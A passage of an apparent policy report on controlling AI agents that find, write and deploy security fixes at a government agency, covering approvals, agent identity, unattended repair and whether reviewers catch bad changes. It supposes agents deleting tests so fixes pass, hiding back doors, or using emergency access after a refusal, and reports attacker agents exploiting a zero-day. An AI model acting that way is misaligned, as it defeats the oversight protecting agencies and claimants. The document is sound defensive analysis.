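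The agency keeps its code in a repository, where each line of development is a branch. The portal's live version comes from one protected branch. The hosting software blocks changes to that branch until all tests pass and someone who neither found the flaw nor wrote the fix approves the new code. The writing agent can edit its own branch but not the protection settings. It can add tests but needs separate approval to remove or weaken existing ones. Without that restriction, the agent could have made its fix pass by deleting the caseworker test.

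A build service then turns the proposed code into the package that the servers will run and calculates the package's hash. The approver, a named official, reads the changed lines and the test results, then signs a record containing the hash, the change number, the name of the target system, an expiry time and a unique serial number. The deployment service releases a package only if its hash matches the one in the signed record.

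The approval is bound to the hash because a change keeps its name and number even when its code is altered. If the official had approved only "change 4127", the writing agent could add a line afterwards and the approval would still appear to cover it. With the hash, the added line makes the comparison fail, so the new version needs a new approval.

The hash has to cover everything that affects how the portal behaves, including software libraries, configuration and changes to the database. Suppose the fix reads a setting that switches the ownership check on or off. If the settings file is outside the package, someone can switch the check off later without changing the approved code.

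The serial number makes the approval usable only once. Without it, an attacker could resubmit an old approval with the package it covers. The hashes would match, and the deployment service would reinstall a version with flaws the agency has since fixed. The expiry time gives similar protection if the agency approves a package but never releases it.

The deployment service is the changer. It is a small program with no AI model in it, so text in a report or a code comment cannot alter what it does. It checks the official's signature, the hash, the expiry time and the serial number, and confirms from the records that the approver took no earlier part in the change. It then obtains a just-in-time credential, a permission issued for one task that expires when the task ends. This one works only on the portal's servers and lasts at most fifteen minutes. No other account can obtain a credential for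 production. The service installs the package, tries to open one dummy claimant's document as another dummy claimant, and restores the previous version if the attempt succeeds.

Short-lived credentials greatly reduce the time a stolen one is useful. A permanent production password works for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the agency makes 200 releases a year and each credential lasts fifteen minutes, production credentials exist for 50 hours in total, or about 0.6% of the year. Risk falls by less than these figures suggest, because an attacker inside the deployment service can wait for the next release.

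The table gives each principal's permissions and shows where an attack fails if an attacker controls that principal and no other.

| Principal | Can read | Can change | Where an attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder agent | Source code | The report queue, by adding entries | The security team cannot reproduce an invented flaw |
| Writing agent | Source code, accepted reports, test results | The test copy and its own branch | A test fails, or the approver rejects the code |
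| Build and test service | The proposed code | Packages and test results | A second, independent build produces a different hash |
| Approver | Reports, proposed code, test results | Approval records | The approver can write no code, so has nothing harmful to approve |
| Deployment service | Packages and approval records | Production | Nothing stops it beforehand; monitoring may detect it |
| Permissions administrator | The permission list | The permission list, if a second administrator agrees | The second administrator refuses |

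Several of these defences are weaker than they appear in the table. A compromised finder cannot damage the portal, but it can leave real flaws out of its reports or tell an attacker about them. The agency can compare the finder's results with another scanner's. It can also restrict the finder's network connections to approved destinations, reached through a monitored gateway, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend for agents in training and evaluation.

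The agent that writes the code is harder to contain. A carefully written back door can pass every test, so only the approver's review can stop it. Permissions can require someone to approve the code, but they cannot ensure that the approver notices the back door. A compromised approver can also do harm without writing any code, by letting a colleague's honest mistake through.

The build service needs its own defence because the approver reads source code, while the servers run a package made from it. An attacker who controls the build can add something to the package, and the approver will then sign the hash of the altered version. A second build on separate machines exposes the difference if engineers have set up the process to produce identical packages from identical code, but many older applications do not build that way.

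Compromising the deployment service alone is still enough to defeat the scheme. The scheme gives one program the power to change production, on the reasoning that an agency can examine and guard a few hundred lines of fixed code far better than a dozen agents with administrators' passwords. Changes to the service and its rules should go through the same approval as changes to the portal. Any two compromised principals may also defeat the scheme, most obviously the writing agent and the approver. Clark and Wilson acknowledged the same limit for clerks who collude.

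### Giving agents their own identities

These checks work only if the system can tell its principals apart. In *Back to the Future*, NIST writes that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. Instead, people commonly give their own passwords to agents or run agents on a laptop under their personal account. The portal's history-based check would then be useless, because an agent's fix and its owner's approval would be recorded under the same name.

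Many agents use a long-lived key that works for anyone who copies it, and NIST notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Better methods already exist. The SPIFFE framework gives each running program a cryptographic identity. OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access through tokens, has an extension that requires whoever presents a token to prove possession of a matching private key, so a stolen token is of little use alone. Another extension lets a token specify a detailed permission, such as releasing one particular package to one system. But NIST acknowledges that just-in-time access, which is granted only when needed, is still far from universal.

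NIST's guidance on identity for agents is at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al.) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside an organisation. It asked the public how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's identity to the human who approves its actions. One possible use case is agents in automated deployment pipelines, which is close to the portal example.

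The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued NIST's series of posts in October. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and still invites more. Booth and colleagues described the final product as a practice guide with example implementations built in NIST's laboratories. It has not yet been published.

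NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a standard baseline. An overlay for agents could state how the SP 800-53 controls on separation of duties and restricted changes apply to AI agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a page updated on 20 October 2026, proposes five use cases, including single agents and multi-agent systems, but the only draft outline on the page is for predictive AI. For now, each federal agency has to work out for itself how the controls apply to agents.

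Systems for identifying AI agents across agencies are even less developed. In August Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a conference that the government has no unified identity system for agents across its agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) described the need as one for digital birth certificates for AI agents. Cossa said that security policy had moved from granting as little access as possible to giving an agent everything it needs to operate independently, and that this could work only with a common identity system. Cossa's office planned to begin testing identity tools in operational settings in the autumn.

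A birth certificate for an agent would establish who created it and when, and would let one agency recognise another agency's agents. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its current instructions, model, tools and stored memory, all of which can change later. To apply the condition on control, the deployment service would also need to know who operates the agent today.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a trusted registry with its authorised roles. Operators would deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Agents would also have to prove that they run the expected, unmodified code. Even with these controls, an agent with valid keys and unmodified code can still follow an instruction that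 an attacker has planted in text it reads.

The same guidance suggests codifying separation of duties among agents through roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". It does not define them in detail, but judging by their names, an Orchestrator assigns tasks, a Reader gathers information and an Actuator makes changes. In the portal example, the finder is a Reader, and the deployment service does an Actuator's work but is not an agent. None of the three roles is an approver, because the agencies address approval separately.

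If the Orchestrator tells the Reader what to look for and the Actuator what to do, it controls both, and their separate accounts provide little separation. An agency could still allow this arrangement, provided that it treats all three as one party. The Orchestrator must then be unable to create an approval or to start a release without one.

### Emergencies, refusals and old systems

Strict enforcement can delay urgent repairs. For example, an intruder might be downloading claimants' documents at three in the morning while the approver isn't answering the phone. Agencies usually prepare for such emergencies with a "break-glass" account, which gives staff temporary permissions they do not normally have. A sensible version requires two on-call staff to open it, expires within an hour, alerts someone outside the team and triggers a review the next day.

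Any such account is also a way around separation of duties, so its powers should be as narrow as the emergency allows. At the benefits agency, it might only be able to switch off document downloads. That would stop the leak but cause some inconvenience, and the repair could wait for an approver. Agents should have no access to the account, because an agent that is refused permission during a task might treat the emergency route as another option.

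If the deployment service breaks down, nobody can release anything, including a fix for the service itself, because no other account can reach production. The agency needs a rehearsed recovery procedure, probably with credentials on a device in a safe. Those credentials allow access to production without the service, so the agency should check regularly that nobody has used them.

A more routine drawback is that these controls also block legitimate work. In Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a policy gate combined with a sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted part of the computer, cut the share of harmful actions carried out from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. At that rate, an agency whose agents attempt 500 harmless tasks a week would have about 55 refusals for staff to sort out. The agency's actual refusal rate could be much higher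 or lower, depending on its rules and the work.

Refusals can lead an organisation to loosen the controls that cause them. In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, the organisation had given its agent broad access to reduce friction. Cossa argues that the trade-off between control and speed is partly an illusion, because precise permissions also get data quickly to the functions that need it. That is plausible once an agency has the permissions right, but getting them right takes time when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. A cautious approach is to start with narrow permissions, record each refusal and widen the permissions only through the approval process used for code.

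Permissions are hardest to separate on old systems. The portal may send its claims to a payment system from the 1980s that has one administrator account and no way to grant narrower access. NIST lists legacy technology among the reasons that overly broad access persists. The agency can put a broker program in front of the old system. Only the broker holds the administrator password, and it accepts only a short list of requests, such as "show claim" or "install approved package". It can check each caller's identity and record the request, even though every request reaches the payment system through the same account.

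A broker helps only if the network blocks every other connection to the old system, and maintenance contractors or forgotten programs often have undocumented connections. Building a broker also requires staff who know which commands are safe, and an agency may have few of them left. An agency that cannot build a reliable broker can still let an agent study a copy of the code and report flaws, and leave the changes to its staff.

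## The case for letting agents repair systems without waiting for approval

In the benefits portal example, the deployment service installs nothing until a named official has signed for it. Supporters of faster repair think agencies cannot wait for a signature on every fix. They would let an agent with narrow permissions install certain fixes as soon as they pass their tests, and have staff review them afterwards.

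Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in Washington in October 2026 that the department no longer has the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop, so he wants agents to "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Rojas was talking about agents' work in general, not patching specifically, and attached conditions. Agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a strong demilitarised zone (a buffer network between the internet and internal systems). Staff would continuously monitor the networks and the tools. Rojas also wants the government to regulate AI and partly disagrees with the administration's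 policy, which Rojas described as giving AI companies free rein.

Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite side at the same event, favouring humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, where the adult is "still responsible for the consequences".

Phogat's point holds whatever happens to budgets, because a staff shortage doesn't make an agent safer. But Rojas's argument doesn't depend on agents being as good as a careful reviewer. If nobody has time to review a patch, the realistic alternative to an unattended agent is a system that stays unpatched for weeks, and the agency is responsible for that too.

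The conditions are demanding, though. By 1 December, Greig reported, the Department of Agriculture was among the federal departments that had recently disclosed breaches. Greig does not connect that breach with the department's own agents, but the breach suggests that a buffer network and monitoring are not enough on their own.

### Directive 26-04 and the three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026, CISA increased the pressure on civilian federal agencies to fix known flaws quickly by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets how soon they must do so. CISA (2026) explained that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Attackers can compare the patched code with the old code to locate the flaw, which makes every unpatched system an easier target.

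Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four variables. Asset exposure is whether the affected system is publicly exposed. KEV status is whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws attackers have already used. Exploit automation is whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack. Technical impact is whether a successful attacker gains total or only partial control. CISA publishes the values of the last three for every flaw with a CVE identifier, the standard public number for a known flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its own systems are exposed.

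Four questions with two possible answers each give 16 combinations. In its explanation *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, sorts them as follows.

| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Three days, with a check for signs of compromise | The flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| Three days | Certain other high-risk cases, such as an exposed system with an automatable flaw that gives total control but is not yet in the catalogue |
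| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several high-risk combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk cases, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed system |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors is present |

Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, reminded its suppliers that the periods are maximums. Before then, CISA was already setting deadlines of a few days. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on.

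Most organisations are much slower than this. According to Tenable, Verizon's annual data breach report found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA cited the report when it issued the directive. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the new timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or other mitigation already exists.

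Even so, the deadline supports unattended repair less than it first appears to. CISA analysed one large civilian agency and found, according to Tenable, that only 1% of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day class and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An agency with 20,000 instances and the same proportions would have about 200 urgent ones. Many of those would be the same flaw on different machines, so one approval could cover dozens of them. An official can read a few proposals in three days. Finding the affected machines, testing the patch and scheduling server restarts probably take longer, and agents could help with all of that without being able to approve anything.

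CISA's accompanying guidance is harder to reconcile with slow approval. For the most urgent flaws, it recommends that agencies identify the scope of the problem within two hours of the flaw entering the catalogue, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies should then collect any evidence that patching might destroy, and apply critical patches, all within 24 hours. Waiting overnight for an approver can use up half of that time.

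The directive's variables also work best for flaws with CVE identifiers, which are mostly in widely distributed software whose supplier writes the patch. A flaw in the benefits agency's own portal code would seldom have an identifier. The deadlines therefore mainly push agencies to install suppliers' patches faster, which is a smaller job for an agent than writing and installing a fix.

### Attacks that take minutes

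Evidence from cyberattacks supports the argument from speed more directly. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, names ARTEX and Cairn among the agent-based attack tools used in the numerous incidents that CISA has handled. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The tools exploit the same kinds of weakness as before, but let attackers work faster and against more targets at once. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. In some Canadian cases that Greig describes, attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours.

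Amazon's threat intelligence team documented one campaign in unusual detail because the attacker left the server running Cairn open to the internet, along with its history of prompts and output. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the attacker gave the agents the addresses of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on those servers. The agents planned and adjusted the attacks without the operator choosing each step.

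Most of the attempts failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. The successful attack was on a server running MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. The agents mapped the program, found its upload feature, and confirmed by testing that one field let them write files outside the intended folder. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, they went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The attacker then used the same flaw to break into a second university.

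No committee can approve a repair in 11 minutes, but an agent with permission to install patches would have had nothing to install, because the attack used a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix existed when the attack began. The university would have had to detect the attack and cut off the server, or to have found the flaw itself beforehand. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, compared the agents' speed with the speed of detection, saying that agents this fast finish before many security teams can manually assess an alert.

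Patching speed mattered more afterwards. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on Monday 23 November and gave agencies until Thursday, Thanksgiving, to act. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that no patched release existed, although Greig wrote that the program's maintainers had fixed the bug. Both accounts can be right if the fix was in the source code but not yet in an installable release. An agency using the program would then have had to build the corrected version itself or take the program offline over the holiday. An agent could take it offline quickly and safely.

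CISA's own recommendations are also mostly about preparation. In its alert, CISA asks organisations to apply security updates promptly, and to remove or otherwise protect any system they cannot yet patch. It also asks them to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. CISA evidently accepts that nobody should have to seek permission during an attack, but it does not propose giving these powers to agents.

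### What automated repair has achieved

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that ended in August 2025, tested on a large scale whether agents could write good fixes. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. Seven teams entered systems that combined AI models with conventional testing tools. The systems ran without human help during the scored round. They earned points for supplying an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch. The organisers checked that each patch stopped the attack and left the program working.

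DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, or 61% of the total. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. They took an average of about 45 minutes to submit a patch. The average task cost about $152, which is much less than most agencies would pay contractors for the same work.

The totals combine the results of all seven teams, so each system's own total was lower. They also don't measure how often a patch passes every test but is still wrong, which matters for unattended repair. The competition showed that automated systems could write many acceptable fixes cheaply, but the patched programs were copies that nobody depended on, so it did not test installing fixes on a live service.

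Later work moved from planted flaws to software in real use. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, some in programs with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so CodeMender is evidence for having agents write fixes while people approve them. Microsoft's MDASH scanner likewise leaves repairs to security teams.

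The models behind these repair systems have improved a great deal since 2025, and the Cairn campaign shows how long agents can now work on live servers without direction. But an attacker can tolerate 148 failed steps on somebody else's database, while an agency's repair agent might destroy the agency's own database with a string of failed changes. The agency therefore needs a much lower failure rate or a way to make failures harmless.

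### Safeguards in place of prior approval

Supporters of unattended repair mostly rely on making failures harmless. Their case fits the earlier test, under which review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, cp(D + R), exceeds its burden, k. D is the damage staff can undo, R is the damage they cannot, and k includes the risk of leaving the flaw open. If attackers have a chance h of exploiting the flaw each day, approval takes w days, and a breach causes a loss of L, waiting adds roughly hwL to k.

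Suppose an unpatched flaw has a 1% chance per day of leading to a breach, a breach would cost $5 million, and approval takes two days. Waiting for approval then has an expected cost of $100,000. If 5% of fixes are bad, each bad fix causes $400,000 of reversible damage, and a reviewer catches half of them, review saves an average of only $10,000 per fix. The agency should therefore install the fix before reviewing it. If attackers have hardly noticed the flaw and the daily chance of a breach is 0.01%, waiting costs only $1,000 and review is worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument for repairing without approval is strong for flaws under active attack and weak for most others.

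The calculation also shows that the safeguards have to keep D small and R close to zero. The usual starting point is a pre-approved class of changes. IT departments already have "standard changes", routine work that a change board authorises once and staff repeat without asking. NIST's CM-3 allows this because each agency decides which kinds of change need control. A named official still approves the class and is accountable for its limits.

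For the benefits portal, the class might cover patches that carry the supplier's valid digital signature, fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue and alter no stored data. The agency would also require a tested way to restore the old version. As with other high-stakes actions, a policy gate, not the agent, should determine whether each patch qualifies. An agent's own fixes are much riskier than a supplier's patches, and an agency would be wise to leave them out of the class at first.

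This arrangement can preserve much of the separation of duties. One agent reports that a server lacks a patch, the gate checks the report against the rules, and the deployment service installs the package. People approve each class of change rather than each individual change. The separation would be lost if the same agent could also edit the rules.

A staged release limits how many people a bad patch can affect. Suppose the portal runs on 40 servers. The deployment service patches two of them, sends them a twentieth of the visitors and monitors errors for ten minutes. If errors stay at their normal level, it continues to ten servers and then to all 40. If errors rise, it automatically restores the previous version on the two servers. A fault that would have affected every claimant for four hours instead affects one in twenty for ten minutes, which is 1/480 of the harm.

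That holds only if the monitoring detects the fault. If a bug breaks one request in a thousand and the first two servers handle 2,000 requests in the ten minutes, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. At three in the morning they might handle only 200, and the chance falls to 18%. Patches that an agent deploys at night, while the approver is asleep, therefore get the weakest test. The deployment service can extend the first stage until the servers have handled enough requests, though this slows the repair.

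Rolling back a security patch restores the flaw it fixed. The deployment service should restrict access to the affected feature before it rolls back, or at least alert someone who can. Rollback can also fail if the new version has saved data in a format the old one cannot read, which is a good reason to keep database changes out of the pre-approved class.

As a last safeguard, an official reviews each change the next working day and reverses any that should not have gone in. If agents install 50 patches a day and staff can review 30, the backlog reaches 200 in ten working days. To keep review from lapsing, the gate should stop automatic installation once the backlog passes a set number. It is uncertain whether reviewers catch bad changes, before or after release, and faulty patches have themselves caused outages.

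### Changes that nobody can undo

None of these safeguards helps with damage that remains after a change is reversed. If a patch accidentally lets strangers open claimants' documents, restoring the old version prevents further access but does not retrieve documents already downloaded. The monitoring might not detect the downloads, because the server would record each one as a successful request. Deleted records can be recovered only from a backup, and a midnight backup lacks everything that arrived since. An agency cannot easily recall payments it has sent, or letters telling people that their benefits have stopped, and it cannot recover evidence that a repair has overwritten.

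The argument for letting agents act before approval does not cover changes that could alter access rules, delete or convert stored data, send money or notices, or affect logs. This excludes the fix to the portal's ownership check, even though the flaw it repairs is serious.

Supporters of unattended repair reasonably reply that waiting can also do irreversible harm. While the official considers the fix, an attacker may be copying documents through the open flaw. L in the formula can be as permanent as R, so a rule that requires approval for every repair with an irreversible risk ignores L.

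The agency can often avoid choosing between the two by switching off document downloads first, as in the break-glass procedure. An agent or a simple program with permission for that one step could do it within seconds. Directive 26-04 leaves room for this because, according to Inside Privacy, taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. FedRAMP similarly lets cloud suppliers limit a flaw until attackers can no longer reach it or automate its use, and the flaw may then not need a full repair. The speed argument is therefore strongest for containment, weaker for reversible patches from suppliers, and weakest for agent-written fixes to code that protects personal data.

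Containment can also harm people if it lasts. If downloads are disabled, a claimant who needs a letter to meet an appeal deadline that afternoon may lose the chance to appeal, and restoring downloads the next day will not help unless the agency extends the deadline.

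## Whether human or AI reviewers catch bad changes in time

Supporters of human approval assume that a second reader catches enough bad changes to justify the delay, which supporters of unattended repair doubt. Permissions and deployment controls do not resolve this disagreement, because they cannot ensure that an approver notices what is wrong with a fix.

The more it costs to wait for approval, the larger the share of bad fixes a reviewer must catch to justify the delay. In the invented example used earlier, 5% of fixes are bad, each bad fix causes $400,000 of damage, approval takes two days and a breach would cost $5 million. A perfect reviewer would prevent an average of $20,000 of damage per fix. To break even, a real reviewer must catch a share of bad fixes equal to the cost of waiting divided by $20,000.

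| Daily chance that attackers exploit the open flaw | Expected cost of a two-day wait | Share of bad fixes the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 50% |
| 1% | $100,000 | Even a perfect reviewer costs more than they save |

Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on the reviewer's skill only in the middle of the range. These figures leave out irreversible damage, which would make review more valuable.

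The result also depends on how fast the review is. If an AI reviewer reads the fix in ten minutes, waiting costs only about $350 even at a 1% daily risk, and catching 2% of bad fixes would cover that cost. An agency that can run an AI check should almost always run one. It is harder to decide whether the AI check can replace the human reviewer.

### Reviewing 400 fixes a week

Suppose agents at a large agency propose 400 fixes a week and a proper review of each takes 45 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 300 hours a week, or 7.5 full-time reviewers working 40 hours each. But nobody reads code for 40 hours a week. If each reviewer spent 25 hours on it, the agency would need 12 reviewers.

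Three full-time reviewers at an agency have 120 hours a week. If 400 fixes are waiting, they can review 160 properly and leave the other 240, or spend 18 minutes on each. Most teams would probably read the fixes that look risky and approve the rest unread. Reviewing fixes in groups helps when the same supplier's patch goes to dozens of machines, but much less when agents write the fixes, since each one is different.

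*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review, and merging adds it to the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

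Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Each developer's own use of AI accounts for a roughly 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI.

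The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but nearly nine in ten of the additional changes went in without one.

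The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silently approving about twice as many as before. It would be surprising if reviewers had suddenly begun to find so much more faultless code, although a reviewer can approve silently after reading every line and finding nothing wrong.

Review became slower as well as thinner. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers. The AI-written ones did not go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time was probably spent waiting for reviewers. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

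An agency might respond differently from this firm, which had a public target for output, paid for unlimited use of AI tools and wanted its code released. An agency without such a target might keep its standards and let the queue grow, which would leave more flaws unfixed for longer.

### What a revert rate can show

At the company, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as AI use grew, and developers who started using AI did not have a larger share of reverts in their own work. These results seem to support having fewer human reviews.

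But engineers revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is better than writing another fix. Let b be the share of released changes that are bad, and r the chance that staff revert a bad one during the period studied. Leaving aside reverts of good changes, the revert rate is

b × r.

If 2% of changes are bad and staff revert half of them, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% are bad and staff revert a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%, although twice as many bad changes have gone in. The share of bad changes that staff revert could easily fall when people read less of the code, because they know less about what changed and take longer to connect a fault with its cause.

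A steady revert rate is decent evidence against sudden, conspicuous failure. If AI-written code had broken the company's product every week, its engineers would have reverted a lot of it. The rate reveals much less about faults that don't disrupt anyone's work. A well-made back door never produces complaints, and a fix that leaves a small hole in the benefits portal's access check produces none until someone finds the hole.

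He and colleagues interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, and warn that the changes the company labels as AI-written may be safer than AI-written changes overall. None of their measures gives a catch rate, which would require knowing how many bad changes reviewers stopped and how many they missed.

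### How people respond to wrong recommendations

Controlled experiments come closer to measuring how often reviewers catch errors, though most are in medicine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

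| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A reviewer with the same error rate on bad fixes would fall just short of the 50% needed in the middle row of the break-even table, and one who performed like the inexperienced readers would fall far short.

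The numbers do not apply directly to code review. The system was simulated, and a 30% error rate is far higher than an agency would accept from a repair agent. A code reviewer can also run the program and see what happens. But a reviewer who sees one bad fix in fifty has much less reason to stay alert than one who sees an error every third or fourth time.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided. The review also finds that explaining an AI recommendation does not reliably help people, and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong one. This matters for repairs because coding agents usually supply a fluent explanation with each fix.

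The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they already viewed AI favourably. Rejecting a fix usually takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to explain the objection and then review the next version.

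An agency employs a reviewer to catch the agent's bad fixes, but when those are rare, approving everything can seem reasonable to the reviewer. If 98% of fixes are good, a reviewer who signs everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests for permission stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because a session could otherwise produce hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. It might show a command to run a setup script without showing what the script would do.

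These reports come from cases where something had already gone wrong, so they do not show what share of approvals fail. An agency can also remove the automatic-approval switch that individual developers can turn on at will, but it cannot as easily stop an official from approving request after request without checking them properly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Microsoft argued in the same consultation for asking people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

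Fewer and clearer requests would help reviewers catch bad changes. An approver can judge a request worded "This change deletes 1,206 records" but may not be able to judge a line of database code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per person and tracking how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers approve them and how often they overrule the agent. If the load passes the limit, the agency should pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

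The same framework recommends planting known-bad changes in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch them. An agency that planted one a week would have 52 results after a year. If reviewers caught 31, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 73%. That is imprecise but much better than guessing c. The deployment service would need to store hashes of the planted changes so that it could refuse to install any that reviewers approved. The agency should also base the planted changes on mistakes its own agents have made, since invented errors may be easier to spot.

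### Why two agents may make the same mistake

An AI reviewer does not get tired, and an agency can run as many copies as it can pay for. But a second agent is a good check only if it tends to notice what the first one missed, and giving it a separate account, as separation of duties requires, does nothing to make that more likely.

Suppose the agent that writes the portal fix and the agent that checks it run on the same model. The fix compares the document owner's number with the claimant number that the visitor's browser sends. A visitor can change the number the browser sends, so the fix does not work. If the model tends to overlook this kind of mistake, the checking agent will probably overlook it too.

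Two agents on different models can still make the same mistake if they share instructions or inputs. If an orchestrating agent wrongly states in the task description that only claimants use the download page, both may accept a fix that locks out caseworkers. Both may also rely on a misleading old code comment that another program has already checked who owns the document. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a multi-agent review system, gives a hypothetical example of how an early mistake could spread. One agent links a change to the wrong issue, and later agents summarise the change based on that issue. Another agent then picks human reviewers with the wrong expertise, instead of people who might have caught the mistake.

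The effect on the number of missed errors can be large. If 2% of changes are bad and the checker misses 10% of bad changes, the share of all changes that are bad and get through is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

If shared errors raise the miss rate to 60%, the share is

0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

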